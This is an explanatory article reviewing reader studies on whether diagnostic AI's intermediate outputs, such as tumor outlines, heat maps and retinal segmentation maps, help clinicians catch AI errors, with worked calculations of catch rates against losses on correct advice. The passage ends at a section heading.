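# Do inspectable intermediate outputs help clinicians catch diagnostic AI errors?

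## What clinicians are asked to check, and how checking can fail

Diagnostic AI systems take a scan, a photograph or a patient's record and return a diagnosis, a disease grade or a recommendation. Many show only that result, but others also display an *intermediate output*, a result the software computes on the way to its diagnosis, such as a map of diseased tissue or a list of detected features. The argument for displaying it is that a doctor cannot follow the arithmetic inside a neural network but can judge whether a marked patch of tissue is really a tumor, and so might notice that a diagnosis rests on a mistake. Experiments are needed to test whether doctors do notice. They have to count how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a display that helps people do the first can also lead them to do the second.

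### A false outline and a wrong cancer stage

Lung cancer staging is one example. Before treatment, many patients have a PET/CT scan, which overlays an ordinary CT with a picture of where a radioactive sugar collects in the body. Tumors take up a lot of this sugar, but so do inflamed lungs, healing ribs and active muscles. In *Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC*, Heimer, Dexl and colleagues (2025) ran the best-performing algorithm from a tumor-outlining competition on the scans of 306 untreated patients. The algorithm produces a *segmentation map*, an image overlay that labels each region of a scan by tissue or disease feature, here as tumor or not tumor. Two imaging specialists then worked out the cancer stage from the algorithm's outlines and compared it with the *reference standard*, the diagnosis that a study treats as correct. In this study, that was the specialists' own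 earlier reading, which drew on the decisions of the hospital's tumor board.

In one patient, the cancer had spread along the lining of the lung. The algorithm outlined that spread well, arguably better than the specialists did by hand. But it also outlined a small spot in the colon that was not tumor, and that one error made the patient's stage too high.

A doctor who saw only the stage would have had to reread the whole scan to find the error. With the outlines, the doctor can check a few specific places, one of them in the colon, and judge whether each really looks like a metastasis. The algorithm's stage matched the reference standard in 207 of the 306 patients, was too high in 88 and was too low in 11. The false outlines far from the lung included worn joints, rib fractures and moving bowel. Heimer and colleagues expect that a meeting of specialists would typically correct most of these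 errors before treatment. Their study evaluated the algorithm but did not test whether doctors who see the outlines catch its errors.

### Computed stages and after-the-fact explanations

A staged system has the form y = f(g(x)), where x is the scan, g turns the scan into the intermediate output, and f turns that output into the diagnosis y. In the lung cancer study, g produced the outlines, and f was the set of staging rules, which the specialists applied by hand.

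*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a type of model, the *concept bottleneck model*, in which one function, g, predicts features that people can name and a second, f, computes the diagnosis from those features. In one example, which grades arthritis on knee X-rays, g scores ten features that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f computes the severity from those scores only. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, she can correct its score and the model recomputes the grade. Such a change is a *concept edit* (the papers call it an intervention). Koh and colleagues list a system for diagnosing retinal disease among recent revivals of the idea; it uses a tissue map as its intermediate output.

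A bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from the predicted features, but other systems can look much the same on the screen without meeting this condition. A network can learn to predict the features and the diagnosis side by side, so correcting a feature doesn't change the diagnosis. Or it can use both the features and the raw image to make the diagnosis, so an edit has some effect but the image still influences the diagnosis directly. Even a true bottleneck may suffer from *leakage*, where the feature scores carry information beyond what the feature names describe.

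Heat maps and most written rationales are a different kind of output. A *heat map*, or saliency map, shows which image regions most influenced a prediction, and software usually makes it after the prediction. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two qualities that users tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, for example by highlighting the lesion, and faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation. A clinician can judge plausibility by eye but not faithfulness, so a convincing heat map may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. They cite an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively scrambled a model's learned parameters and found that several popular methods still produced similar heat maps. Those heat maps depended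 more on the image's edges and textures than on anything the model had learned. A language model's written rationale can likewise be sensible without describing how the model reached the diagnosis.

A heat map can still expose an error. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested commercial software that puts a colored overlay on suspected bleeding in head CTs. In one scan, the overlay marked a calcium deposit deep in the brain, which a radiologist would normally recognize at once. But a heat map produced after the fact cannot confirm a diagnosis, because color in the right place is weak evidence that the model relied on that spot. The user also cannot correct the heat map and have the model recompute the diagnosis.

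### The work of checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against one's own correct judgment. *Overtrust* is relying on an AI more than its accuracy warrants. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias and sorts the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found both kinds, but prescribing errors also fell dramatically when the alerts were correct. Following the software is usually right, and a clinician who learns to distrust all of its advice will do worse.

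In a 2017 review summarized by Romeo and Conti, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera attribute much of people's failure to check automated advice to *verification complexity*, the amount of work it takes to establish that the advice is right. People are more likely to trust the advice unduly when it is harder to check. High accuracy also contributes, because people stop scrutinizing a system they have come to regard as reliable.

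On this account, an intermediate output helps when it makes checking easier. Confirming one bone spur takes less effort than grading a knee from scratch. But each added output is one more thing to check. In the lung cancer study, the algorithm drew 2,042 outlines, or nearly seven per patient, and about one in eight was false. Checking all of a patient's outlines might take as long as reading the scan unaided. It also wouldn't reveal the 69 tumor sites the algorithm missed, because those have no outlines. To find them, a clinician would have to search the rest of the body.

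The paper on the prescribing experiment concludes that verification is the key to telling correct advice from incorrect, but that the interventions tested up to then, including those aimed at verification, had little success.

### Four steps to a catch

For an intermediate output to rescue a wrong diagnosis, four things have to happen in order:

1. The error shows in the intermediate output.
2. The clinician looks at it.
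3. The clinician recognizes it as an error.
4. The clinician changes the diagnosis, and changes it to the right one.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the chain thins out. Say that 60% of wrong diagnoses leave a visible trace in the intermediate output, that clinicians look closely at 65% of those, recognize the error in 50% of the ones they look at, and then arrive at the right diagnosis in 80% of the ones they recognize. Multiplying gives

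0.60 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.156.

Out of 1,000 wrong diagnoses, 600 leave a trace on the display, and clinicians examine 390 of those, recognize 195 as wrong and correct 156. Although at least half of the remaining errors make it through to the next step each time, about 84% of the original errors are not corrected this way. Even perfectly diligent and expert clinicians would miss the 400 errors that never appeared on the display.

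Some errors in stroke imaging software show up in its intermediate outputs, but others do not. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that maps blood flow in the brain and computes the volume of tissue already dead. For a 79-year-old man with paralysis on his right side, the software returned a volume of 0 mL, although damaged tissue was visible on the plain CT. A graph of his head movement had spikes that meant the flow measurements were unreliable, so anyone who opened it had good reason to discard the result. The software also returned 0 mL for a 92-year-old woman with a small stroke in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Her flow map was blank, which could mean either that her brain was healthy or that the method could not detect the injury. Doctors found the stroke on MRI.

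How often clinicians recognize a visible error depends on what the error looks like. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers of mammograms corrected the AI's false alarms in 63% of cases when the mark lay on a coarse benign calcification (29 of 46), 46% when it lay on fine benign calcifications (81 of 177), and 21% when it lay on a benign mass (9 of 42). These rates depend on whether readers looked at the mark and changed the decision, as well as on whether they recognized the error. Still, the threefold difference between types of finding suggests that recognition explains a good part of the variation, since a coarse calcification usually looks harmless to a trained reader and a benign mass often does not.

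A clinician can correctly reject the AI's diagnosis and still replace it with another wrong one. The spikes in the movement graph are grounds for rejecting the figure of 0 mL, but they do not show the true volume.

### Correct map, wrong diagnosis

Checking fails at its first step whenever the error arises in f, where the software uses the intermediate output to reach a diagnosis, because the intermediate output itself is accurate.

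*Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke* (Zedde, Merlino and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely instance. One patient's blood-flow maps may have shown a new event on top of long-standing poor circulation, to which the brain had partly adapted. The software applied fixed cutoffs, which researchers had validated mainly on patients with a freshly blocked large artery, and labeled part of the brain as dead. A plain CT three days later showed no new damage. The patient could not have an MRI, so a small injury remains possible, but more likely the flow maps were right and the cutoffs were wrong for this patient. If so, a doctor who checked the maps for accuracy would have approved them.

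If every feature score is correct but the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can correct the diagnosis by editing the scores only if they make one false. Otherwise, they have to overrule the final step, which requires knowing how the findings bear on the disease, and the software was supposed to save them that work. Checking the map and finding it accurate may also make the wrong diagnosis more believable than it would have been alone.

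Missing information has much the same effect. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The tool assesses only the severity of the COVID-19. They wrote two cases in which the patient needed a hospital bed because of the cancer or its treatment, so that the tool would wrongly recommend discharge. A chart of the factors behind such a recommendation can be accurate and still not show the emergency, because the tool's inputs don't include it.

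An intermediate output can also be wrong when the final answer is right. In 21 of the 306 lung cancer patients, the algorithm drew false outlines but still gave the correct stage. A doctor who notices one of these errors can lower accuracy if it leads them to reject the stage.

### Counting errors caught against correct advice lost

Most of the evidence comes from *reader studies*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. To find out what an intermediate output adds, a study should compare clinicians who see only the AI's diagnosis with clinicians who see the same diagnosis plus that output. The effect on accuracy then depends on three quantities.

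The AI error rate, e, is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of those cases in which the clinician's final answer is nevertheless right, and d is the gain in catch rate from showing the extra output. It is a difference between two conditions, so it will usually be smaller than the product of the four steps: clinicians catch some errors from the scan itself, whatever else is on the screen. The *correct-advice loss*, c, is the fall in the clinician's accuracy on cases the AI got right, caused by showing the extra output. Weighting each change by how often it can occur gives

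net change in accuracy = e × d − (1 − e) × c.

In an invented example, the AI errs in 10% of cases. Seeing its intermediate output raises the share of errors that clinicians catch by 20 percentage points, but also raises the share of correct diagnoses they abandon by 3 points. In 1,000 cases, they catch 20 more of the 100 errors and abandon 27 more of the 900 correct diagnoses. Seven fewer patients therefore get the right diagnosis, and accuracy falls by 0.7 points.

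The two sides balance when e × d equals (1 − e) × c. Solving for e gives the *break-even error rate*,

e = c / (c + d),

which in the example is 3/23, or about 13%. If the AI errs more often than that, showing the output raises accuracy, and if it errs less often, showing it lowers accuracy. (When c is zero or negative and d is positive, the output helps at any error rate and there is nothing to break even on.) An awkward consequence follows for improving systems. As an AI gets more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to lose, so an intermediate output that paid its way with last year's model may stop doing so with this year's.

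Pedrini and colleagues ran the hemorrhage software on 2,153 consecutive emergency head CTs and compared its results with the attending radiologist's final report. The software missed 53 bleeds and raised 101 false alarms, an error rate of about 7%. At that rate, the invented values of d and c would give a loss of roughly 1.4 points.

The overall error rate combines a rate of about 27% when the software flagged a bleed with a rate of about 3% when it flagged nothing. The same d and c would produce a gain of 3.2 points on flagged scans and a loss of 2.3 points on unflagged ones. The loss would probably be larger, because an unflagged scan has no overlay to inspect, so the share of errors caught is very unlikely to rise by 20 points. A clinic could reasonably ask for a careful check of every flagged scan without asking for the same check of every unflagged one.

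### Averages, satisfaction and trust

Studies most readily report average accuracy, which depends on how many wrong AI diagnoses the researchers include in the test. Suppose a reader study makes the AI wrong in half of its cases so that there are enough errors to analyze. If d is 20 points and c is 3, average accuracy rises by 8.5 points. In a clinic where the AI errs in 10% of cases, the same behavior would lower average accuracy by 0.7 points. Clinicians' behavior might also change, since people who see an error in every other case have reason to grow suspicious, so d and c may not carry over from the laboratory. An average can also hide a cluster of failures. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that classifies bone marrow cells well in general but fails on a rare form most common in aggressive disease, where the right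 answer matters most.

Asking clinicians how they feel about the output does not fix this problem. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where they had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

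Wysocki and colleagues had 23 clinicians judge five patients with the tool's score alone, then five more with an explanation added. The explanation did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. The researchers separately recorded whether clinicians agreed with planted wrong recommendations. That is the right thing to record, but each condition included only one patient with a wrong recommendation, so the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from differences between the two patients.

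Even a correct count of errors doesn't show how their consequences differ. In lung cancer, a false metastasis can move a patient from surgery intended to cure to drugs intended to prolong life, while a missed one can lead to major surgery with little chance of a cure. In head CT, a missed bleed leaves an emergency untreated, while a false alarm may lead a doctor to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient. Which error matters more also depends on the setting. Screening programs usually prioritize finding disease, as Gitau notes, but a test used to confirm an existing suspicion may call for a different balance between missed disease and false alarms.

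The remedy is to count missed disease and false alarms separately and give each its own weight. If an intermediate output removes 12 false alarms and adds 4 missed cancers in 1,000 cases, accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points. But if one missed cancer does as much harm as five false alarms, the output prevents 12 units of harm and causes 20. Readers cannot make this calculation when a study reports only overall accuracy.

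## Following wrong advice: mammograms, tumor samples, brain vessels and PET/CT scans

Researchers can measure how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately inserting errors into its advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

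### A label and nothing else

Accuracy collapsed on the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the figures by experience:

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

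The right-hand column shows the catch rate. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, though. The experiment did not include readings without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted, and right suggestions probably raised accuracy in one column while wrong ones lowered it in the other. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), then right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

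A trial in lung pathology did include readings without AI, and it used a working model that made its own mistakes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, with a four-week break between rounds. The pathologists saw the model's predicted label in one round and worked alone in the other, and half started with the AI.

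The label was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings (2.3%). All eight pathologists read every case, so those 120 readings presumably came from just 15 cases. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 (21.7%), a rate close to that of the less experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. In 93 of the 120, their diagnosis matched the wrong label.

Pathologists probably weren't deferring to the AI in most of the 93 readings that matched its wrong label. In 81 of them, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four diagnostic tasks offered only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong independently would automatically match a wrong label. Pathologists switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings. Without the AI, they could have been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings (32.5%), so the wrong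 labels lowered their accuracy by at most 11 percentage points.

The most likely reason for the contrast with the mammography experiment is that the lung model's mistakes were mostly on cases that pathologists also misread. When researchers choose the wrong suggestions themselves, they can attach them to cases that most readers would get right alone, where a wrong suggestion can lower accuracy more. A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't measure how much the AI lowered accuracy.

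In the lung trial, pathologists also rejected correct labels, which led to far more wrong diagnoses than accepting wrong labels did. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it, but pathologists who copied the label every time would have scored 97.7%. That works out to about 340 readings in which the label was right and the pathologist was wrong, compared with 94 in which both were wrong. The balance could differ elsewhere, because the trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for developing the model, and the model may err more often on another hospital's slides.

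### Partway to the AI's number

When an AI suggests a number instead of a label, a doctor can move partway toward it rather than just accept or reject it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 28 pathology experts who estimated *tumor cell percentage*, the share of cells in a tissue sample that are tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumor DNA can miss a mutation. The experts judged 20 images on their own and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI.

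The AI's intermediate output was a classification of each detected cell as tumor or not, from which it computed the percentage of tumor cells. The experts saw the percentage, the detected cells marked on the image, and example images meant to explain the model's reasoning. So in principle, they could look for cells that the AI had misclassified.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common sequencing method. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Those 38 errors account for the paper's headline automation bias rate of 7%.

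The 7% figure is 38 out of all 560 aided estimates, including the many for which the AI was on the correct side of the line and could not have caused such an error. If the AI had been on the wrong side for 4 of the 20 images, for example, the experts would have received wrong advice 112 times, and the rate among those cases would be 34%. Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% fits the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other specialties. But a rate calculated over all aided estimates depends on how often each AI errs, so the match is weak evidence that the doctors were equally vigilant.

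Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without AI. Estimating percentages by eye is imprecise, and a person who judges the same image twice may estimate above 25% once and below it the other time. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they used the AI. Average error can fall even when harmful crossings of the 25% line outnumber helpful ones, because an estimate changes the decision only if it crosses that line, however far it moves.

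In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number had a weight of 0.44. Ignoring the model's constant term, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would answer about 29%. Moving partway toward a second opinion is often sensible. But if the true figure is 20%, an estimate of 29% is high enough for the expert to send an unsuitable sample for sequencing.

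For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were as frequent with the countdown as without it, at 19 of 280 estimates each, but the final estimates in those cases were further off with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The weight the experts gave the AI's number rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Time pressure seems to have pulled the experts further toward the AI without making harmful changes more frequent, although 19 events per condition are too few to rule out a moderate change in frequency. A countdown is also an odd substitute for clinical time pressure, which usually comes from a backlog of cases.

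Experts with more years in practice relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident during the aided round relied on it more, so their confidence did not indicate that they had checked the advice.

The experiment doesn't show whether the marked cells helped, because the experts never saw the AI's percentage without them. Ten seconds is also very little time to inspect many cells, and finding one misclassified cell barely changes the percentage. To challenge the AI's figure, an expert would have to judge whether the mistakes across the whole image make it too high or too low, which is nearly as hard as making the estimate without the AI.

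### False marks on healthy tissue

AI output should be easier to check when it marks a few places and the doctor only has to decide whether each one shows disease. Doctors respond differently to marks on healthy tissue than to disease left unmarked, so studies need to count these two errors separately.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 MR angiography scans, which show the brain's arteries. They read the scans with and without commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed. Ten scans had a false mark, usually on a loop in a vessel or on a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch begins. The other ten had only correct marks.

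The study design encouraged reliance on the software. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which the software was right, and they were told to look at its marks before the original images. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

Three of the nine readers were residents with no more than a year of experience in brain imaging. In 19 of 30 readings without the software, they gave the falsely marked spots a rating of 1. With the software, they did so in 7 of 30. The three board-certified radiologists went from 18 of 30 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the three specialists in brain imaging stayed at 19 of 30.

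A move from 1 to 2 ("likely not present") shows doubt, not a wrong diagnosis, so the ratings alone could exaggerate the problem. The follow-up recommendations are better evidence. For the same false marks, the residents recommended another MRI 9 times without the software and 21 times with it, while the specialists recommended one 8 times without it and 6 times with it.

The software also helped the residents substantially, raising the share of true aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. With 12 aneurysms and three residents, that means about 11 more detections, compared with 12 more unnecessary MRIs. The specialists had little to gain, since they already found 94% without the software. In this small sample, whether doctors checked a mark or simply accepted it depended largely on their experience.

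In a 2026 mammogram experiment, readers did better on falsely marked images than on the same images without AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with commercial software that outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 14 of the 60 were normal mammograms that the software had falsely marked. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the AI and 39% with it.

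The software marked three regions in one of the normal mammograms. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman for more tests when they read the image alone, but only two did with the marks on the screen.

Perhaps the outlines led readers to look closely and recognize harmless tissue. But the scores in this example were 35, 35 and 10, and a reader could easily take such low numbers as reassurance. In that case, readers were following the AI's score, not catching its false marks. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that the effect of a false mark depends on what readers would have thought without it. The Nottingham readers were already suspicious of most of these normal mammograms, whereas the residents in the aneurysm study had mostly seen nothing wrong.

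Frood, Willaime and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, planted both kinds of error in the same test. Nine doctors reported on 15 PET/CT scans of patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They worked first without assistance and then, six weeks later, with outlines of the disease that seemed to come from an AI but were drawn by a radiologist. Five scans had correct outlines, five had extra outlines on healthy tissue, and five lacked outlines for some of the disease. The extra outlines marked tissue that takes up the radioactive sugar for harmless reasons, such as the tonsils, a type of fat that burns sugar to make heat, and the bowel of a patient taking the diabetes drug metformin.

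After each scan, the doctors answered a questionnaire that asked whether the AI had wrongly added anything. They failed to point out the false outlines in 14 of 44 readings (31.8%), but the false outlines led to a misinterpretation in only 5 of the 44 (11%): two by trainees, two by junior consultants and one by a senior consultant. A doctor can leave a false region out of a report without mentioning it on the questionnaire, so the reports are a better measure of harm than the questionnaire answers.

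### Disease with no mark

When the AI misses disease, it doesn't show readers where to look, as it does with a false mark, and the missing mark can seem like evidence that the tissue is healthy.

The Nottingham experiment used 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that the software had not detected. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. The software helped readers clear normal mammograms, but it roughly halved their detection of the cancers it missed. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes them as ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program with a median of 14 years' experience. Experience protected the specialists in the aneurysm study from false marks, but it did not protect these readers when the software failed to mark a cancer.

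An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), may partly explain this. Radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately overall, so this was an efficient way to search, but it becomes a weakness when the cancer is in an area that gets less attention.

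In the Nottingham experiment, however, the changes in gaze were tiny. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Differences this small can hardly account for a 32-point fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. If so, telling them to search the whole image would not solve the problem.

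Trusting an unmarked image is also reasonable most of the time. Kim and colleagues consider software that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy scans, in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm. Of 1,000 scans, 20 would show an aneurysm. The software would mark about 18 of these, along with about 162 healthy scans. About one in ten marked scans would contain an aneurysm, compared with fewer than one in 400 unmarked scans. A radiologist who searched every unmarked scan with full attention would almost always find nothing, which makes it hard to stay alert.

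Comments from the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study suggest why they trusted the software not to miss aneurysms. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The study did not test missed aneurysms.

The lymphoma study found the opposite pattern. The doctors overlooked missing outlines in 5 of 44 readings (11.4%), compared with 14 of 44 for false outlines. The missing outlines affected the report in 3 of the 44 readings, all by trainees. Junior and senior consultants noticed every missing outline.

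One likely reason is that lymphoma usually shows up brightly on a PET scan, so disease missing from the outlines is still easy to see. A faint cancer in dense breast tissue is harder to notice. The false outlines were also on bright spots, and to reject them readers need to know what besides lymphoma makes tissue bright.

The questionnaire probably helped too, since the doctors were asked after every scan whether the AI had missed any disease, which would prompt most people to look for omissions. They also had much longer to notice them, with a median of 13.3 minutes per aided scan, while the Nottingham readers typically took 25 to 34 seconds per case. A map can therefore lead readers to overlook disease it leaves unmarked, but mainly when the disease is inconspicuous and they have little time or reason to search beyond the marks.

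### Approving outlines

In some work, the outline is the product the doctor approves. Hering, Westphal and colleagues (2024), in *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans*, had three radiologists outline 261 melanoma metastases on follow-up scans, once by hand and once starting from an AI's outlines. The radiologists could accept, correct or discard each AI outline. Treatment had made 54 of the metastases disappear, so the correct answer for those was no outline.

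Two of the three radiologists accepted more than half of the AI's outlines unchanged. The final outlines still matched the reference standard about as well as hand-drawn ones, and the radiologists' average working time per patient fell by about a third.

Across the three radiologists, the number of metastases wrongly recorded as gone fell from 67 to 52 out of 621 readings, while the number of outlines drawn where the metastasis had disappeared rose from 39 to 44 out of 162. The increase could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if people occasionally approve an outline they would not have drawn themselves.

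The radiologists also agreed with each other more when they started from the AI's outlines, especially on metastases smaller than 10 mm. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better outlines, because radiologists who accept the same wrong outline also agree.

Hering and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study does not show what share of errors clinicians catch. Radiotherapy would be an obvious place to measure this, because doctors there routinely approve software-drawn outlines of tumors and nearby organs before anyone plans the radiation beams. The usual evaluations of these outlines do not measure it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes comparisons with hand-drawn outlines, ratings by clinicians, and blinded tests of whether a person can tell a machine's outline from a human's. Other studies calculate how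 much the radiation dose would change, and most find little or no difference. A high rating may mean that the outline is excellent or that the reviewer missed its errors. To find out which, researchers would have to include outlines with known errors and count how many the reviewers correct.

### When errors are rare

Errors were common in most of these experiments. The suggestion was wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms in the Dratsch experiment. False or missing marks affected 47% of the Nottingham cases, and planted errors affected two-thirds of the lymphoma scans. In the lung trial, the label was wrong only 2.3% of the time.

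If frequent errors make people suspicious, tests with many AI errors will overestimate how often doctors catch errors in clinics where the AI rarely fails. But doctors can react only to the errors they notice. In the lung trial, the researchers withheld the right answers until both rounds were over, and in ordinary practice confirmation may come weeks later or never. A radiologist who accepts most of the wrong suggestions will think the AI is more accurate than it is. This may be why catch rates in the Dratsch experiment were so low even though almost one in three suggestions was wrong.

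We can't tell how strong the effect is by comparing these studies. The catch rate was 21.7% in the lung trial and between 19.8% and 45.5% in the mammography experiment, but the two differed in the doctors, the task and the difficulty of the cases as well as in the error rate. None of the studies ran a proper test, which would show the same cases the AI got wrong to two groups of similar doctors, with few other errors mixed in for one group and many for the other.

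Tests with many software errors also distort the balance between benefit and harm, even if doctors behave as they would at work. In the Nottingham test set, the software missed 14 of 40 cancers. Suppose that in practice it misses 10 of every 100. With a 32-point fall in detection on those 10, readers would miss about three more cancers, but they would still find more overall if the software's marks helped them detect four more among the other 90. The 32-point fall is a reason to worry about the cancers that the software misses, but it doesn't show that screening with the software finds fewer cancers overall.

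With the aneurysm software, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Half of the marked scans in the test had a false mark, but based on Kim and colleagues' figures, about nine in ten marked scans would be false alarms in practice. If the residents behaved as they did in the test, they would find five or six more aneurysms per 1,000 scans and order roughly 65 more unnecessary MRIs. In the test, the increases in aneurysms found and unnecessary MRIs were almost equal. Residents who met so many false alarms would probably become more skeptical, which would spare some patients an MRI but might also lead the residents to dismiss real aneurysms.

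The proportion of sick patients in a test can also affect readers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to measure this effect in breast radiologists, using equal numbers of women with and without cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez summarizes, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in half the images has good reason to search each one harder than a reader who expects it in one of 200.

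Researchers add errors because natural ones are slow to collect. The lung trial needed 658 cases to get about 15 with a wrong label, and a few unusual cases among those 15 could change its catch rate considerably. At the same error rate, a trial would need nearly 4,400 cases to get 100 with a wrong label. If eight pathologists read each case with and without the AI, they would do about 70,000 readings.

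## Retinal scans: an AI's disease map shown beside its diagnosis

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) measured what a segmentation map adds to an AI's diagnosis of eye disease. Optometrists saw some diagnoses with the map and others without it. The diagnoses came from software that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

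### From scan to referral

The system described in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) starts from an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan. OCT resembles ultrasound but uses near-infrared light, and it shows the layers of the retina in three dimensions, in detail as fine as about 5 thousandths of a millimeter. In the main experiment, each scan had 128 slices through the macula, the central part of the retina that provides sharp vision.

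In the first stage, a neural network turns the scan into a segmentation map by assigning every point to one of 15 classes. The classes include normal tissue, signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and flaws in the image such as a gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists made the training examples by hand, coloring in only about three slices from each of 877 scans, which let them cover many more patients than coloring whole scans would have.

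In the second stage, another network uses the map, without the original scan, to suggest one of Moorfields' four referral categories: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It also estimates the probability of individual conditions. DeepMind trained this network on maps of 14,884 scans, paired with the patients' diagnoses. The urgent category is for abnormal new blood vessels under the retina. In older people, these leaky vessels cause the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration, which can permanently damage sight if treatment comes late.

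De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. The system was wrong for 55 of them (5.5%). The best two of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan. A comparison network that went from the scan to the referral without a map also had an error rate of 5.5%, so computing the map first neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

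The map made it easier to adapt the system to other equipment. On scans from a second manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%, because the first network mistook the unfamiliar appearance of the retina for extra layers. DeepMind retrained only that network, adding 152 scans from the new device, and the system then made 4 errors in 116 patients (3.4%). A clinician could also hope to catch this kind of failure, since anyone who knows the retina's anatomy can see that a map with extra layers is wrong.

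### What DeepMind hoped the map would do

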